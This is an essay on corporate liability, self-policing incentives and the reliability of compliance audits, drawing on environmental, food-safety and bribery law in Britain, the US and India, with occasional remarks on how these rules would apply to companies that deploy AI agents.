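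In an earlier paper, Alberini and Austin found that states with strict liability had more spills, and continued to have more after adopting it. This doesn't show that the rule failed, because states with serious spills are also more likely to adopt it. In their 1999 study, they therefore first estimated how likely each state was to adopt strict liability, and used that estimate in place of the actual law. Strict liability appeared to make spills less severe only after this correction. In the published version (Alberini and Austin, 2002), they conclude that strict liability reduces both the frequency and the severity of spills.

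The result depends heavily on this correction, which assumes that the variables that predict adoption affect current spills only through adoption. Some of them, such as past injuries from spills, may well affect current spills in other ways. The study is still better evidence than a simple comparison of states, which would have led to the opposite conclusion.

The benefit varied with firm size. In states with strict liability, smaller firms were associated with more releases. The 1999 draft suggested that larger companies were widely moving risky work into small ones, which have less to lose from a large claim. Austin and Alberini (2001) wrote more cautiously that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes but had not necessarily become more numerous. The data cannot settle this because they are state totals and do not identify the firm responsible for each spill. Firms were also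 classed as small if they had fewer than 20 employees, which is only a rough guide to their assets.

The Kepone case shows how the shift can work. In 1973 Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company run by two of its former employees. Both companies illegally discharged Kepone into the James River in Virginia. The authorities fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but the company was worth $32 at the time and never paid.

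A large deployer could do something similar by hiring a contractor with no money to run its AI agents. Offering the contractor a due-diligence defence would change little, since a company worth $32 has little to lose if it is found liable. The law would have to make the larger company answer for how it chose and supervised the contractor, as Ontario's workplace safety law does.

### What firms reported under EPA's Audit Policy

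In the early 1990s, several American firms told regulators that they had discovered illegal emissions from practices everyone had thought harmless. The best-known case involved the brewer Coors in Colorado. Regulators imposed large fines for these violations, which they might never have found themselves. Companies complained that the law punished them for looking, a problem Arlen described in theory at about the same time.

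EPA responded in 1995 with its Audit Policy, which it revised in May 2000. An EPA fine has an "economic benefit" part, which takes away what the firm gained by breaking the rule, and a "gravity" part, which punishes the firm. EPA waives the whole gravity part if the firm found the violation through systematic auditing, disclosed it within 21 days without being prompted, and corrected it within 60 days. The firm must also cooperate and prevent a recurrence. Repeated violations and those that may cause serious harm do not qualify. If the firm found the violation some other way but meets the remaining conditions, EPA cuts the gravity part by 75 percent. EPA also promises not to recommend prosecution if managers were not involved in the violation and did not conceal or condone it.

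By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or possible violations at more than 2,700 facilities, and EPA described use of its Audit Policy as widespread. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) examined what firms had disclosed by comparing 137 Audit Policy cases from 1994 to 1999, containing about 3,400 violations, with more than 18,000 cases from EPA's ordinary enforcement.

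| | Audit Policy cases | EPA's administrative cases | Court cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of the law on reporting hazardous chemicals to local authorities | 72.2% | 10.6% | 1.6% |
| Violations of the Clean Water Act | 6.6% | 26.3% | 13.9% |
| Violations of the Clean Air Act | 0.2% | 11.1% | 20.7% |
| Average fine per violation, before any Audit Policy reduction | $5,674 | $17,800 | $527,236 |

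Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5 percent of the violations disclosed under the Audit Policy and 17 percent of those EPA found by its usual methods. Three very large cases account for over 40 percent of the Audit Policy violations, but the pattern remains if each case is counted once. In a typical case, the telephone company GTE disclosed 600 violations at 314 sites, of which 511 were failures to tell the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid.

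Pfaff and Sanchirico offer an explanation based on the two parts of the fine. Let F be the full fine, x the share of it that is gravity, and p the firm's estimate of the chance that EPA will find the violation anyway. A firm that reports pays (1 − x)F for certain. A firm that keeps quiet expects to pay pF. Reporting is cheaper when

p > 1 − x

Whether a company is better off reporting depends on its chance of being caught and the share of the fine that is waived, not on the size of the fine. GTE had saved only $52,264 by not reporting its batteries, and EPA waived a gravity penalty of $2.38 million, about 98 percent of the combined total. GTE was therefore better off reporting if it thought its chance of being caught was above roughly 2 percent.

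Suppose a factory commits an emissions violation that saves it $60,000 in filter repairs and carries a gravity penalty of $40,000. Reporting the violation costs it $60,000 and being caught costs it $100,000, so it gains by keeping quiet unless the chance of detection is above 60 percent. Taking away the profit from a violation is sensible, but it means that the policy encourages reporting least where cheating saved the most.

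There are other possible explanations. Missing forms may be cheaper to find than leaks. Neighbours may be able to sue over a disclosed emission but not over a late form that the firm has already corrected. Firms might also report trivial violations to keep inspectors away from serious ones. Pfaff and Sanchirico could not test these explanations against one another. They also could not see the audits that firms acted on without telling EPA. A factory that quietly repairs a leak has done much of what society wants, but it earns no credit under the policy.

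They suggest dropping the requirement to disclose. The EPA would instead reduce the fine to the extent that the firm's own audit had helped the agency discover the violation. In the wholesaler's case, monitoring raised the chance of detection from 20 to 50 percent. Cutting a £1 million fine to £400,000 would keep the expected fine for each incident at £200,000, so the wholesaler's only added expense would be the monitoring itself. But the authority could find it difficult to work out how much the firm's records had contributed to its case.

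In 2015, EPA made minor disclosures even easier by introducing an online portal that automatically resolves qualifying cases involving only chemical-reporting violations. The portal saves effort for both EPA and companies, but it does nothing to bring in reports of serious emissions. EPA also did little early on to find out whether the policy worked. According to *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing*, its only formal evaluation had been a voluntary survey of a small number of participating companies in 1999.

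### Which firms police themselves in earnest

A firm that discloses a few violations may have a serious auditing programme or merely want to look as though it does. Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, tested this by looking at pollution afterwards. Facilities that had committed to police themselves later had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators inspected them less closely. But the study found strong evidence of these effects only among facilities with clean records, not among those with a history of violations.

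Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when firms keep such promises, using data on American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily, and if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with poor records were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

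Both studies compare facilities that chose to take part with others that did not. Well-run facilities may be more likely to volunteer, which could account for some of the improvement. This is a less likely explanation for the weak results among poor performers, which suggest that authorities may struggle to reform careless firms by offering them credit for self-policing.

Researchers disagree about whether inspections lead firms to disclose more. *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* compared all 551 companies that used the Audit Policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 companies that had not used it but had been caught breaking environmental law. It found that large companies were more likely to use the policy, but found no sign that inspections and enforcement increased its use. It concluded that regulators can do relatively little to encourage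 self-policing. By contrast, Short and Toffel's *Coerced Confessions* (2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose after recent enforcement activity.

The choice of comparison group may explain the difference. Companies that EPA has caught have probably been inspected more often than the average company. If inspections also encourage disclosure, comparing disclosers with these companies would hide much of that effect. The case for keeping up inspections therefore seems stronger than the case against, especially as Short and Toffel's 2010 study links inspections to what firms do after making a commitment.

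### Compulsory monitoring at English sewage works

A law can also require every firm to monitor itself, so that a firm cannot avoid finding problems by choosing not to look. Since about 2010, water companies in England have taken most of the samples that determine whether their sewage works comply with their environmental permits. Staff at Southern Water, which serves parts of south-east England, evaded this monitoring by arranging for some works to have no treated water flowing out when a sample was due, for instance by taking sewage away in tankers. No sample could then be taken, so the laboratory results could all be accurate and still misrepresent how the works performed.

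Ofwat, the water industry's economic regulator, concluded in 2019 that Southern Water had manipulated its sampling and misreported its performance. It imposed a package worth £126 million, nearly all of it in rebates to customers. In a separate prosecution in 2021, a court fined the company £90 million after it pleaded guilty to 51 pollution offences committed between 2010 and 2015. Five employees had already been convicted of obstructing officials who came to collect records. The employees said the company's lawyers had told them not to hand over the data.

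Automatic equipment has revealed more. In 2021 the regulators opened investigations into sewage works across England after companies that were installing new flow monitors admitted that many works might be treating less sewage than their permits required. The investigations led to a £104.5 million penalty for Thames Water in 2025. By the end of 2023, companies had also fitted monitors to every storm overflow, the outlets that release untreated sewage when heavy rain fills the pipes. The monitors recorded about 464,000 spills that year, compared with about 301,000 in 2022. The weather in 2023 was unusually wet and more overflows had monitors, so the increase does not measure how much worse the companies' performance had become.

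Parliament has since made the data harder to hide. A 2021 law requires companies to publish details of storm overflow spills within an hour, and a 2025 law allows prison sentences of up to two years for people who obstruct investigations. In July 2025 a commission set up by the government recommended replacing the companies' own sampling with a more automated and open system, in which outsiders would check the results. The government supported the change, and in January 2026 it published a white paper proposing wider reform of the industry, including a single new regulator.

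### Records that can convict the firm that keeps them

Some American states tried to encourage honest audits by keeping them out of court. Oregon passed the first such law in 1993. According to an August 2001 EPA list that Pfaff and Sanchirico reproduce, 25 states had an audit privilege, which lets a firm withhold certain audit documents from its opponents. Twenty of these states, and Rhode Island, offered some form of immunity from penalties. The EPA considered laws that combined privilege with immunity far too broad and threatened to take away the states' authority to enforce federal rules.

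A privilege that lets a company withhold its audits fits badly with a due-diligence defence. The company needs its audits to prove that it checked its system, so it would want to show the court the favourable ones and withhold the rest. A court could prevent this by requiring any company that relies on one audit to hand over all of them. The company would then have to decide whether its full record helped its case, which is close to the judge's question of whether it exercised due diligence.

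Although Keen and colleagues worry that harsh judgments discourage record-keeping, they advise companies to carry out detailed risk assessments and keep them on file. These assessments can show that a company knew about a danger, but they can also show what was foreseeable at the time and why the company chose one precaution over another. Rio Tinto Alcan lacked evidence on those last two points.

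Compulsory records give a company a different reason to cheat. Suppose the law required the wholesaler to review 50 of its purchasing agent's payments on dates fixed in advance. The manager could have staff make the doubtful payments by hand on those days, and the sample would look clean, much as Southern Water's did. It would be safer to have the software log every payment and someone outside the company choose afterwards which ones to examine. The penalty for a missing or altered log would also have to be at least as high as the penalty for what the log might reveal. If the penalty could be £5 million for an undisclosed payment to a sanctioned supplier but only £100,000 for a lost log, the wholesaler would have a financial reason to get rid of the log.

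## Food safety: a complete defence and the private audits that grew around it

Under British food law, a shop that sells unsafe food has a complete defence, not just grounds for a smaller fine, if it proves that it took proper care. This defence dates from 1990, and supermarkets responded by demanding far more evidence from their suppliers. Much of that evidence now comes from private auditors, whom the suppliers usually pay.

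### What section 21 asks a seller to prove

Britain introduced the defence after public alarm over listeria in cheese, salmonella in eggs and botulism in yoghurt, as Chris Lyddon recalls in the trade publication just-food. Under the previous law, a shop could often defend itself with a written warranty from its supplier. Section 21 of the *Food Safety Act 1990* is stricter and requires the defendant to prove that it took "all reasonable precautions" and exercised "all due diligence" to avoid an offence by itself or by anyone under its control. Lawyers usually take the first phrase to mean setting up a proper system and the second, making sure it works. This reading is close to the Canadian test.

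What is reasonable depends on the size of the business. In *Garrett v Boots Chemists Ltd*, a 1980 case about a similar defence, Boots had sold pencils that contained too much lead. It had told its suppliers to comply with the safety rules but had not tested any pencils itself, and the court rejected its defence. The judge remarked that a village shop might not have to do as much as a large retailer.

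The 1990 Act makes the defence easier for a seller that neither prepared the food nor imported it into Great Britain.

| Seller | What it must prove |
|---|---|
| Prepared or imported the food | It took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence |
| Bought the food in Britain and sells it under its own brand | Someone outside its control caused the offence or supplied wrong information; it made reasonable checks or reasonably relied on the supplier's; it had no reason to suspect an offence |
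| Bought the food in Britain and sells it under another firm's brand | Someone outside its control caused the offence or supplied wrong information; it could not reasonably have been expected to know of an offence |

A supermarket needs evidence of checks on its own-brand soup but may not need it for a well-known manufacturer's soup. Importers do not get that exception, and the Food Standards Agency's guide for businesses, *The Food Safety Act 1990* (2009), warns them not to rely solely on a warranty from someone outside the jurisdiction of British courts.

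The easier terms now matter mainly for food of the wrong quality and for misleading labels, because Parliament has removed the Act's original offence of selling unsafe food. In England, regulations from 2013 cover unsafe food instead. They contain a general defence in almost the same words, as the High Court's *R (Tesco Stores Limited) v Birmingham Magistrates’ Court* (2020) explains.

A seller that blames someone else must give the prosecutor written notice, with whatever identifying information it has, at least seven clear days before the hearing. If it has already appeared in court over the offence, it must also give the notice within a month of its first appearance. Section 20 of the *Food Safety Act 1990* allows a court to convict the person at fault, whether or not anyone prosecutes the seller. These rules discourage vague accusations and give sellers a reason to keep track of where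 their food came from.

Suppose the wholesaler's purchasing agent buys "extra virgin" olive oil from a British bottler, and the bottles turn out to contain a cheaper oil. If the wholesaler sells the oil under the bottler's brand, it can blame the bottler without proving that it tested anything, but it must show that it could not reasonably have known about the substitution. If the agent's records show that the oil cost half the usual price, the prosecutor will ask why nobody noticed. If the agent had instead ordered the oil directly from Spain, the wholesaler would be the importer and would need the full defence.

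### From supplier promises to private standards

Wheelock (1991), in *Initial Impact of the Food Safety Act*, called the new defence the Act's significant innovation and expected it to require many food businesses to take positive action to stay within the law. Henson, in *Lessons from Private Food Safety Standards as a Governance Mechanism*, describes how the large supermarkets had previously told suppliers which controls they expected and accepted the suppliers' own assurances or reports from consultants. After 1990 the suppliers' assurances were no longer enough, so the supermarkets set up their own teams of inspectors.

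Retailers inspected factories because tests of finished food often miss contamination. If one pack in a hundred is contaminated, a retailer that tests 60 random packs has a 45 percent chance of finding a bad one. It would need to test about 300 for a 95 percent chance, and it can't sell a pack after opening it. An inspector who finds a broken refrigerator can prevent contamination that product testing would probably miss.

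But employing inspectors was expensive, especially as supermarkets bought more food from abroad. It also slowed changes of supplier, since someone had to inspect each new one. Henson and Northen (1998), in *Economic determinants of food safety controls in supply of retailer own-branded products*, argued that retailers encouraged outside inspection agencies as a way to cut these costs while keeping the risk acceptable. Jill Hobbs and William Kerr, writing in 1992, expected the Act's monitoring costs to push firms into closer relationships with their suppliers.

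In 1998 the British Retail Consortium, the supermarkets' trade association, published a shared standard for factories that made own-brand food, which let one independent audit of a factory serve several retailers. The standard, now called BRCGS, spread well beyond Britain. Henson reports that five or six such standards cover most of the world's more than 100,000 certified food factories. Certification is legally voluntary, but a factory that wants to sell to a large supermarket often has little choice. Many retailers also expect their suppliers to buy only from certified firms.

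It is harder to say how much of this the defence caused. *Public and private incentives to adopt enhanced food safety controls* calls the Act a major factor in the early development of private standards, and the timing is consistent with that. But supermarkets were also selling more food under their own names, which exposed them to more blame when something went wrong, and the food scares had damaged public trust. Retailers in Germany, France and the Netherlands developed standards too, without the British Act, though European law was placing more responsibility on food businesses. The defence probably made British retailers act sooner and keep better evidence, but they had other reasons to inspect suppliers.

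This history also doesn't establish that food became safer. Henson and Northen explain why the inspection system took the form it did, but they don't measure how many illnesses it prevented. Comparing contamination in certified and uncertified factories, before and after certification, would be more informative. Some large buyers also have doubts. The Global Food Safety Initiative, an industry scheme, was meant to let buyers treat the main standards as equivalent, but Henson notes that some retailers now insist on a particular standard or add their own requirements. Others never entirely stopped checking suppliers themselves.

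### Good policies and mouldy grapes

In June 2015, after a customer complained, an environmental health officer found six items past their use-by dates at a Tesco Express in Bournville, Birmingham. The city council did not prosecute. Tesco said it would put things right and invited the council to come back. When the officer returned in April 2016, she found 29 out-of-date items, one of them 17 days past its date. In June 2017, after another complaint, officers found 25 out-of-date items at a second store and 13 at a third, including grapes with visible mould.

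Tesco's detailed written procedures required staff to check food with a short shelf life every evening and destroy whatever was unsold. Staff also had to make a separate check in the afternoon, and could remove anything they would not buy themselves. The store manager was responsible for making sure all this happened. In *Birmingham City Council v Tesco Stores Ltd* (Birmingham Magistrates' Court, 2021), the council counted 256 missed opportunities to check the products, which Tesco blamed on human error.

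Tesco at first pleaded due diligence and also argued that the food was not unsafe. A microbiologist it had hired was prepared to say that customers could have eaten it without harm if they had followed the cooking instructions. A district judge refused to admit this evidence, and the High Court agreed in April 2020 that the law treats food past its use-by date as unsafe. Tesco pleaded guilty that September to 22 offences involving 67 items, as Birmingham City Council's *Tesco fined £7.5m for selling out of date food* (2021) reports. No court therefore ruled on its due-diligence defence, but it would have been difficult to win because in Bournville the council had warned the company itself about the same fault ten months earlier. In 1971, Tesco had escaped conviction by blaming a store manager.

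The judge fined Tesco £7.56 million. The calculation began at £10 million, added 20 percent for the number of shops and offences, then took off 10 percent for mitigating factors and a further 30 percent for the guilty pleas. Both sides had agreed that Tesco's culpability was medium, because it had systems but its staff did not follow them well enough. A written system can therefore help a company at sentencing even after it has failed as a defence.

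This is a large fine for 67 items of food, but it comes to only about £2,600 for each of Tesco's roughly 2,900 stores. At £12 an hour for shop work, that would pay for a little over half an hour of extra checking a day in each store for one year. A retailer that expected such a fine only once a decade would save money by skipping the extra checks, unless it also worried about its reputation. Other fines have been much smaller, such as the £160,000 Tesco paid for similar offences prosecuted in Reading.

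Asda did go to trial. In July 2021, after warning its Sinfin store in Derby twice, officers found 18 out-of-date items there, some six months past their dates. In October 2024 a judge convicted the company of 11 offences and fined it £250,000. Derby City Council's *Asda Stores Ltd fined after Trading Standards investigation* explains that Asda had failed to prove that it had implemented its system properly or had improved it after the warnings. Food Manufacture's *Shelf life of safety* (2025) describes another prosecution, over 59 items at a store in Huyton, again after warnings. Asda said it had since replaced its date-checking process.

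Both companies had policies, but the courts paid more attention to what officers had found on the shelves. The case against Asda nearly did not reach court. Under British law, a business can choose one council as its "primary authority" to advise it on the rules, and if the business follows approved advice, that council can block action by others. Asda's primary authority blocked Derby's prosecution, and the city had to appeal to a government office and then to a minister. Birmingham needed similar permission for its later charges against Tesco. A company deserves protection when it follows official advice, but not when its staff ignore the written plan that was approved.

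### The American rule for company officers

American food law is stricter. A company that ships contaminated food commits a crime even if it took every reasonable precaution, although a dealer that bought the food in good faith can escape criminal penalties with a signed guaranty from its American supplier. The guaranty resembles the warranty that British shops could use before 1990. Prosecutors can also charge the people who run the company.

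Joseph Dotterweich ran a firm that bought medicines from manufacturers and sold them under its own label. Two shipments were mislabelled or below strength. A jury convicted Dotterweich but couldn't agree about the company. In 1943 the US Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four, without proof that he knew about the faults. The majority thought it fairer to place the risk on people who could at least inform themselves about the dangers than on a helpless public.

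John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 874 stores and about 36,000 employees. In 1970 federal inspectors told him that rodents had infested the company's warehouse in Philadelphia. The next year they found the same problem in Baltimore, and rodents were still getting into that warehouse in March 1972. Park said he had asked his staff about it, had learned that the manager in charge was dealing with it, and did not see what more he could usefully have done. A jury convicted him, and the judge fined him $250.

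The Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *United States v. Park* (1975). An officer is guilty if he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and failed to do so. He is excused only if he was powerless to prevent it, however careful he was, so the defence is much narrower than the British one. But his burden of proof is lighter. Once he produces some evidence that he was powerless, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt, whereas a British defendant must prove its care on the balance of probabilities.

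This rule is good at getting the attention of people who control budgets. Park had passed the Baltimore problem to the same organisation that had let him down in Philadelphia, and a personal risk of conviction would have given him a reason to check its work. Few executives would worry about a $250 fine, but the penalties can be heavier. Jack and Peter DeCoster ran an Iowa egg company whose eggs caused a large salmonella outbreak in 2010. Both pleaded guilty under the *Park* rule and received three-month prison sentences, although prosecutors had found no one at the company who knew it was selling contaminated eggs. An appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016.

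The objection is that almost any senior manager could, in principle, have prevented almost any violation by spending more or closing the plant. If courts take that literally, the excuse will rarely succeed, and the rule punishes people for their position. A due-diligence defence avoids this unfairness, but it also lets executives point to evidence of care, commonly audit certificates, that may be worth very little.

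### Top marks before an outbreak

Peanut Corporation of America made peanut butter and peanut paste for other food companies. In 2008 AIB International, a private inspection company, rated its plant in Blakely, Georgia, "superior". Within months, salmonella in the company's products began to make people ill. Authorities identified 714 people sickened in the outbreak, which may have contributed to nine deaths. *The New York Times* reported in 2009 that the auditor was an expert in fresh produce who had not known that peanuts readily carry salmonella.

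The peanut company had paid for that audit, and Kellogg relied on audits of this kind when it bought the company's peanut paste. Nestlé instead sent its own inspectors to the Blakely plant in 2002 and to the company's Texas plant in 2006. They found poor conditions, and Nestlé refused to buy. The inspections took place years apart, so the comparison is imperfect, but Nestlé's inspectors worked for the company that would suffer if they missed something.

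Better auditors might not have been enough. The peanut company sometimes shipped products after tests had found salmonella, or sent customers false laboratory certificates. Like the forged hygiene certificate in the wholesaler's lettuce case, the false certificates would have passed any check that only confirmed a certificate existed. The company's chief executive, Stewart Parnell, received a 28-year prison sentence in 2015.

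In July 2011 an auditor working for a subcontractor of PrimusLabs gave the packing house of Jensen Farms, a melon grower in Colorado, a score of 96 percent and a "superior" rating. Six days later the first person fell ill in a listeria outbreak that killed 33 people. The farm had recently started washing its melons with equipment designed for potatoes, and the auditor had noted that the wash water contained no disinfectant. He did not treat this as a serious fault, because federal guidance recommended disinfectant but did not require it. The brothers who owned the farm had not set out to deceive anyone, but they later pleaded guilty to misdemeanours that required no proof of intent, and a judge sentenced them to probation and home detention.

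The two audits failed for different reasons. In Georgia the auditor lacked the relevant expertise, and in Colorado he saw the problem but scored the farm against a checklist that gave it little weight. In both cases, the business under inspection was a customer of the auditor or of the firm that sent him. Two notorious cases don't show how often audits fail, because audits that correctly pass a clean factory go unreported. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that letting companies choose their auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries. To find out how much this matters, researchers would have to change who chooses the auditor and measure the result.

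### What changed when plants could not choose their auditors

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied audits of polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required these plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution three times a year. An audit firm could not inspect the same plant for more than three years in a row, each audit team had to renew its licence every two years, and the state could ban auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost around 40,000 to do properly, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

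The researchers and the state regulator randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and left 240 in the old one. Under the new system:

- the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said
- engineers from independent colleges repeated 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks
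- from the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000

Repeat measurements at plants in the old system showed that auditors had falsely put 29 percent of readings within the legal limit. They reported that 7 percent of plants were over the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, when the true figure was 59 percent, according to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*. They tended to report readings just below the limit, which were less likely to attract attention than very low ones.

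Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly at the plants that had not chosen them, so the fall was not due to better auditors joining.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports this as a 28 percent reduction. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came mainly from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator saving its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations, which gave the dirtiest plants the most reason to respond to honest reports.

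The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants. When the researchers capped the highest 1 percent of readings, the reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to believe those readings were real. The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show which one mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers think the changes depend on one another. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of the work, and an auditor who needed the plant to rehire him would have a reason to be lenient even if someone occasionally checked his readings.

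Rechecking one reading in five is effective against an auditor who falsifies repeatedly. A single false reading has a 20 percent chance of being rechecked. If he falsifies five, the chance that at least one is rechecked rises to about 67 percent, and if he falsifies ten, to about 89 percent. The same arithmetic would apply to a reviewer who approves an AI agent's orders without looking at them.

Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. A supermarket can lose customers if the food audits it relies on are wrong, whereas a textile factory in Gujarat may lose nothing from a wrong audit. That should make supermarkets demand more accurate audits. A complete defence could weaken this pressure if courts accepted a certificate as sufficient proof of care, because having the certificate would then matter more to the supermarket than whether it was accurate. Section 21 partly guards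 against this because a supermarket's reliance on its supplier's checks must be reasonable.

### Does a defence produce care or paperwork?

Kimberly Krawiec argues in *Organizational Misconduct* that any rule which reduces a company's liability because of its internal compliance programme is likely to fail. Courts and regulators don't know enough about whether such programmes work, so companies adopt largely cosmetic ones that lower their liability without reducing misconduct. The law then deters too little misconduct, and companies spend a lot of money on compliance work that achieves nothing. Krawiec reads the research on compliance programmes as showing that many companies have adopted cosmetic programmes of this kind.

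The sociologist Lauren Edelman offered an explanation of how courts come to accept such programmes. When a law is vague, companies decide for themselves what counts as compliance, usually by creating policies, training and complaints offices. As these become normal, judges start to treat them as signs that a company obeys the law. In a 2011 study of 1,024 American federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999, Edelman and colleagues found that judges increasingly gave weight to such structures without looking closely at whether they worked. Food audits could follow the same path, since retailers helped write the standards they would later cite as proof of care.

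This is good evidence that judges can be too trusting, but it doesn't show that the programmes were useless. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly (2006) studied the results of such programmes at 708 American workplaces from 1971 to 2002. Diversity training did little to increase the number of women and Black people in management. Workplaces that made a person or committee responsible for progress did better, and their other programmes worked better too. Programmes seem more likely to be genuine when someone is responsible for their results.

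Some evidence also favours certificates. Kala Viswanathan, Matthew Johnson and Michael Toffel (2024) studied American workplaces with certified safety management systems. They found that safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification, but estimated that certification also reduced injuries and illnesses by about 20 percent. They could not assign certificates at random, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat, but it still counts against the view that certified systems are generally cosmetic.

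Krawiec's argument is strongest where a court can see the programme but not its results. An officer in Birmingham could read the dates in a Tesco chiller and see what staff had failed to do, despite the company's policies. A listeria risk in a packing house is much harder to see. A purchasing agent's work includes both kinds of problem. Anyone with access to the records can check whether the agent paid a supplier missing from the approved list, but judging whether it should have doubted a plausible certificate takes skill and time. A judge who accepted the wholesaler's monitoring because it caught payments to unapproved suppliers would know little about how well it caught certificates the agent should have doubted.

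## Failure-to-prevent offences: reasonable procedures as the only way out

Under Britain's three failure-to-prevent offences, a company's compliance programme is usually its only defence, so it matters whether courts can recognise a cosmetic one. A company commits such an offence when someone acting for it commits a particular kind of crime, even if no director knew. It escapes conviction if it proves that it had proper procedures to prevent that crime. Parliament created the bribery offence in 2010, and it took effect in July 2011. Parliament added offences covering the facilitation of tax evasion in 2017 and fraud in 2023, but the fraud offence did not take effect until 1 September 2025.

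### Three offences with different terms

| | Bribery | Facilitating tax evasion | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Someone acting for the company bribes another person | Someone acting for the company criminally helps a taxpayer evade British or foreign tax | Someone acting for the company commits a listed fraud offence |
| Who acts for the company | Anyone performing services for it or on its behalf | Employees, agents and others performing services for it or on its behalf | The same, plus subsidiaries |
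| Intended benefit | Business, or a business advantage, for the company | None required | A benefit to the company or, in some cases, its clients |
| Size of company | Any | Any | Large organisations only |
| Defence | "Adequate" procedures | Reasonable procedures, or proof that it was reasonable to have none | Reasonable procedures, or proof that it was reasonable to have none |

The tax offence requires two crimes by other people: a taxpayer must evade tax, and someone acting for the company must deliberately help. An accountancy firm is therefore not liable if a client deceives its accountant into helping. Mayer Brown's *Eye on economic crime* (2025) explains that a company has a defence if it had reasonable prevention procedures, or if it was unreasonable to expect it to have any. The second branch might help a company that had almost no risk to manage.

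Lawyers disagree about whether "adequate" requires more than "reasonable". DWF's *Failure to prevent fraud* (2026) calls it a higher test, while a House of Lords committee concluded in 2019 that the two words should mean the same. A literal reading of "adequate" would be harsh, because by the time a court looks at the procedures, they have already failed to stop at least one bribe.

The Home Office's guidance on the fraud offence, *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* (2024), explains that a company can be liable even if it gains nothing, as long as the fraudster intended it to benefit. Benefiting the company need not be the fraudster's main aim. A salesperson who deceives customers to earn commission also increases the company's sales, so a court can infer an intention to benefit the company. Prosecutors can charge the company without charging the salesperson, but they must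 still prove beyond reasonable doubt that the salesperson committed fraud.

An organisation is large if it met at least two of these thresholds in the previous financial year: more than 250 employees, more than £36 million in turnover and more than £18 million in assets. Horder (2025), in *Corporate criminal liability under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, objects that a small firm can also fail to prevent a massive fraud. This objection is even stronger for companies that run AI agents, since a firm with few staff can now send a very large number of messages and payments.

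### What the guidance expects

According to DWF, the government's guidance on all three offences uses the same six principles:

- commitment from senior management
- risk assessment
- procedures in proportion to the risk
- due diligence, which here means checks on the people and firms that act for the company
- communication, including training
- monitoring and review

On fraud, the Home Office says that a company will rarely be reasonable in having no risk assessment, and that a court may reject the defence if the assessment is out of date. It says a company that decides not to guard against a particular risk should record the decision and who authorised it. It also suggests making someone responsible for detecting fraud, testing the preventive measures and investigating suspicions. These recommendations cover more of Arlen and Kraakman's policing measures than the Canadian test does. Reporting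 is still voluntary, although prosecutors consider a company's disclosure and cooperation when they decide whether to charge it.

One of the Home Office's examples resembles the Southern Water case. In the example, the head of a company's technical department falsifies discharge monitoring so that the company can avoid penalties for pollution. The company could then be guilty of failing to prevent fraud, on top of any environmental offence.

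A company that follows the guidance strictly can still be convicted if it has ignored a risk specific to its business, and a company that departs from it may still persuade a court that its procedures were reasonable. An American buyer of contaminated land can work through a list of inquiries and know when they are complete, but a British company has to guess what a court would consider reasonable, with very few judgments to guide it.

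### Fifteen years of the bribery offence, one contested verdict

Only one jury has considered the bribery defence. Skansen Interiors, a London refurbishment contractor with about 30 staff, won contracts worth £6 million after its managing director arranged bribes to a project manager involved in the tenders. A new chief executive discovered the scheme, stopped the final payment and reported the bribery to the authorities. Skansen argued that a small firm working from one open-plan office did not need elaborate rules, and pointed to its general policies on honesty and its controls on payments. The jury convicted the company in 2018. By then Skansen was dormant and had no money, so the judge gave it an absolute discharge, which carries no punishment.

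The verdict shows that general policies and a block on the last payment may not be enough. Because juries give no reasons, companies can't tell from it what would have been enough. It also gave other companies a reason not to report, since this company's own report had led to its conviction.

Most of the other cases have ended in a settlement or a guilty plea. The oil services company Petrofac admitted seven offences of failing to prevent bribery in 2021 (Mondaq, *What is to come from the SFO in 2026*). Other companies have signed deferred prosecution agreements, under which a prosecutor suspends the case if the company pays a penalty and meets other conditions. A judge must approve the terms. The Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which handles the largest fraud and bribery cases, had made 13 such agreements by May 2026 (Alston & Bird, 2026). Three, with businesses belonging to Tesco, Serco and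 G4S, concerned fraud or false accounting. The other ten concerned bribery, and most included a failure-to-prevent charge. The Crown Prosecution Service made a separate £585 million agreement with the gambling company Entain in 2023, also over failure to prevent bribery.

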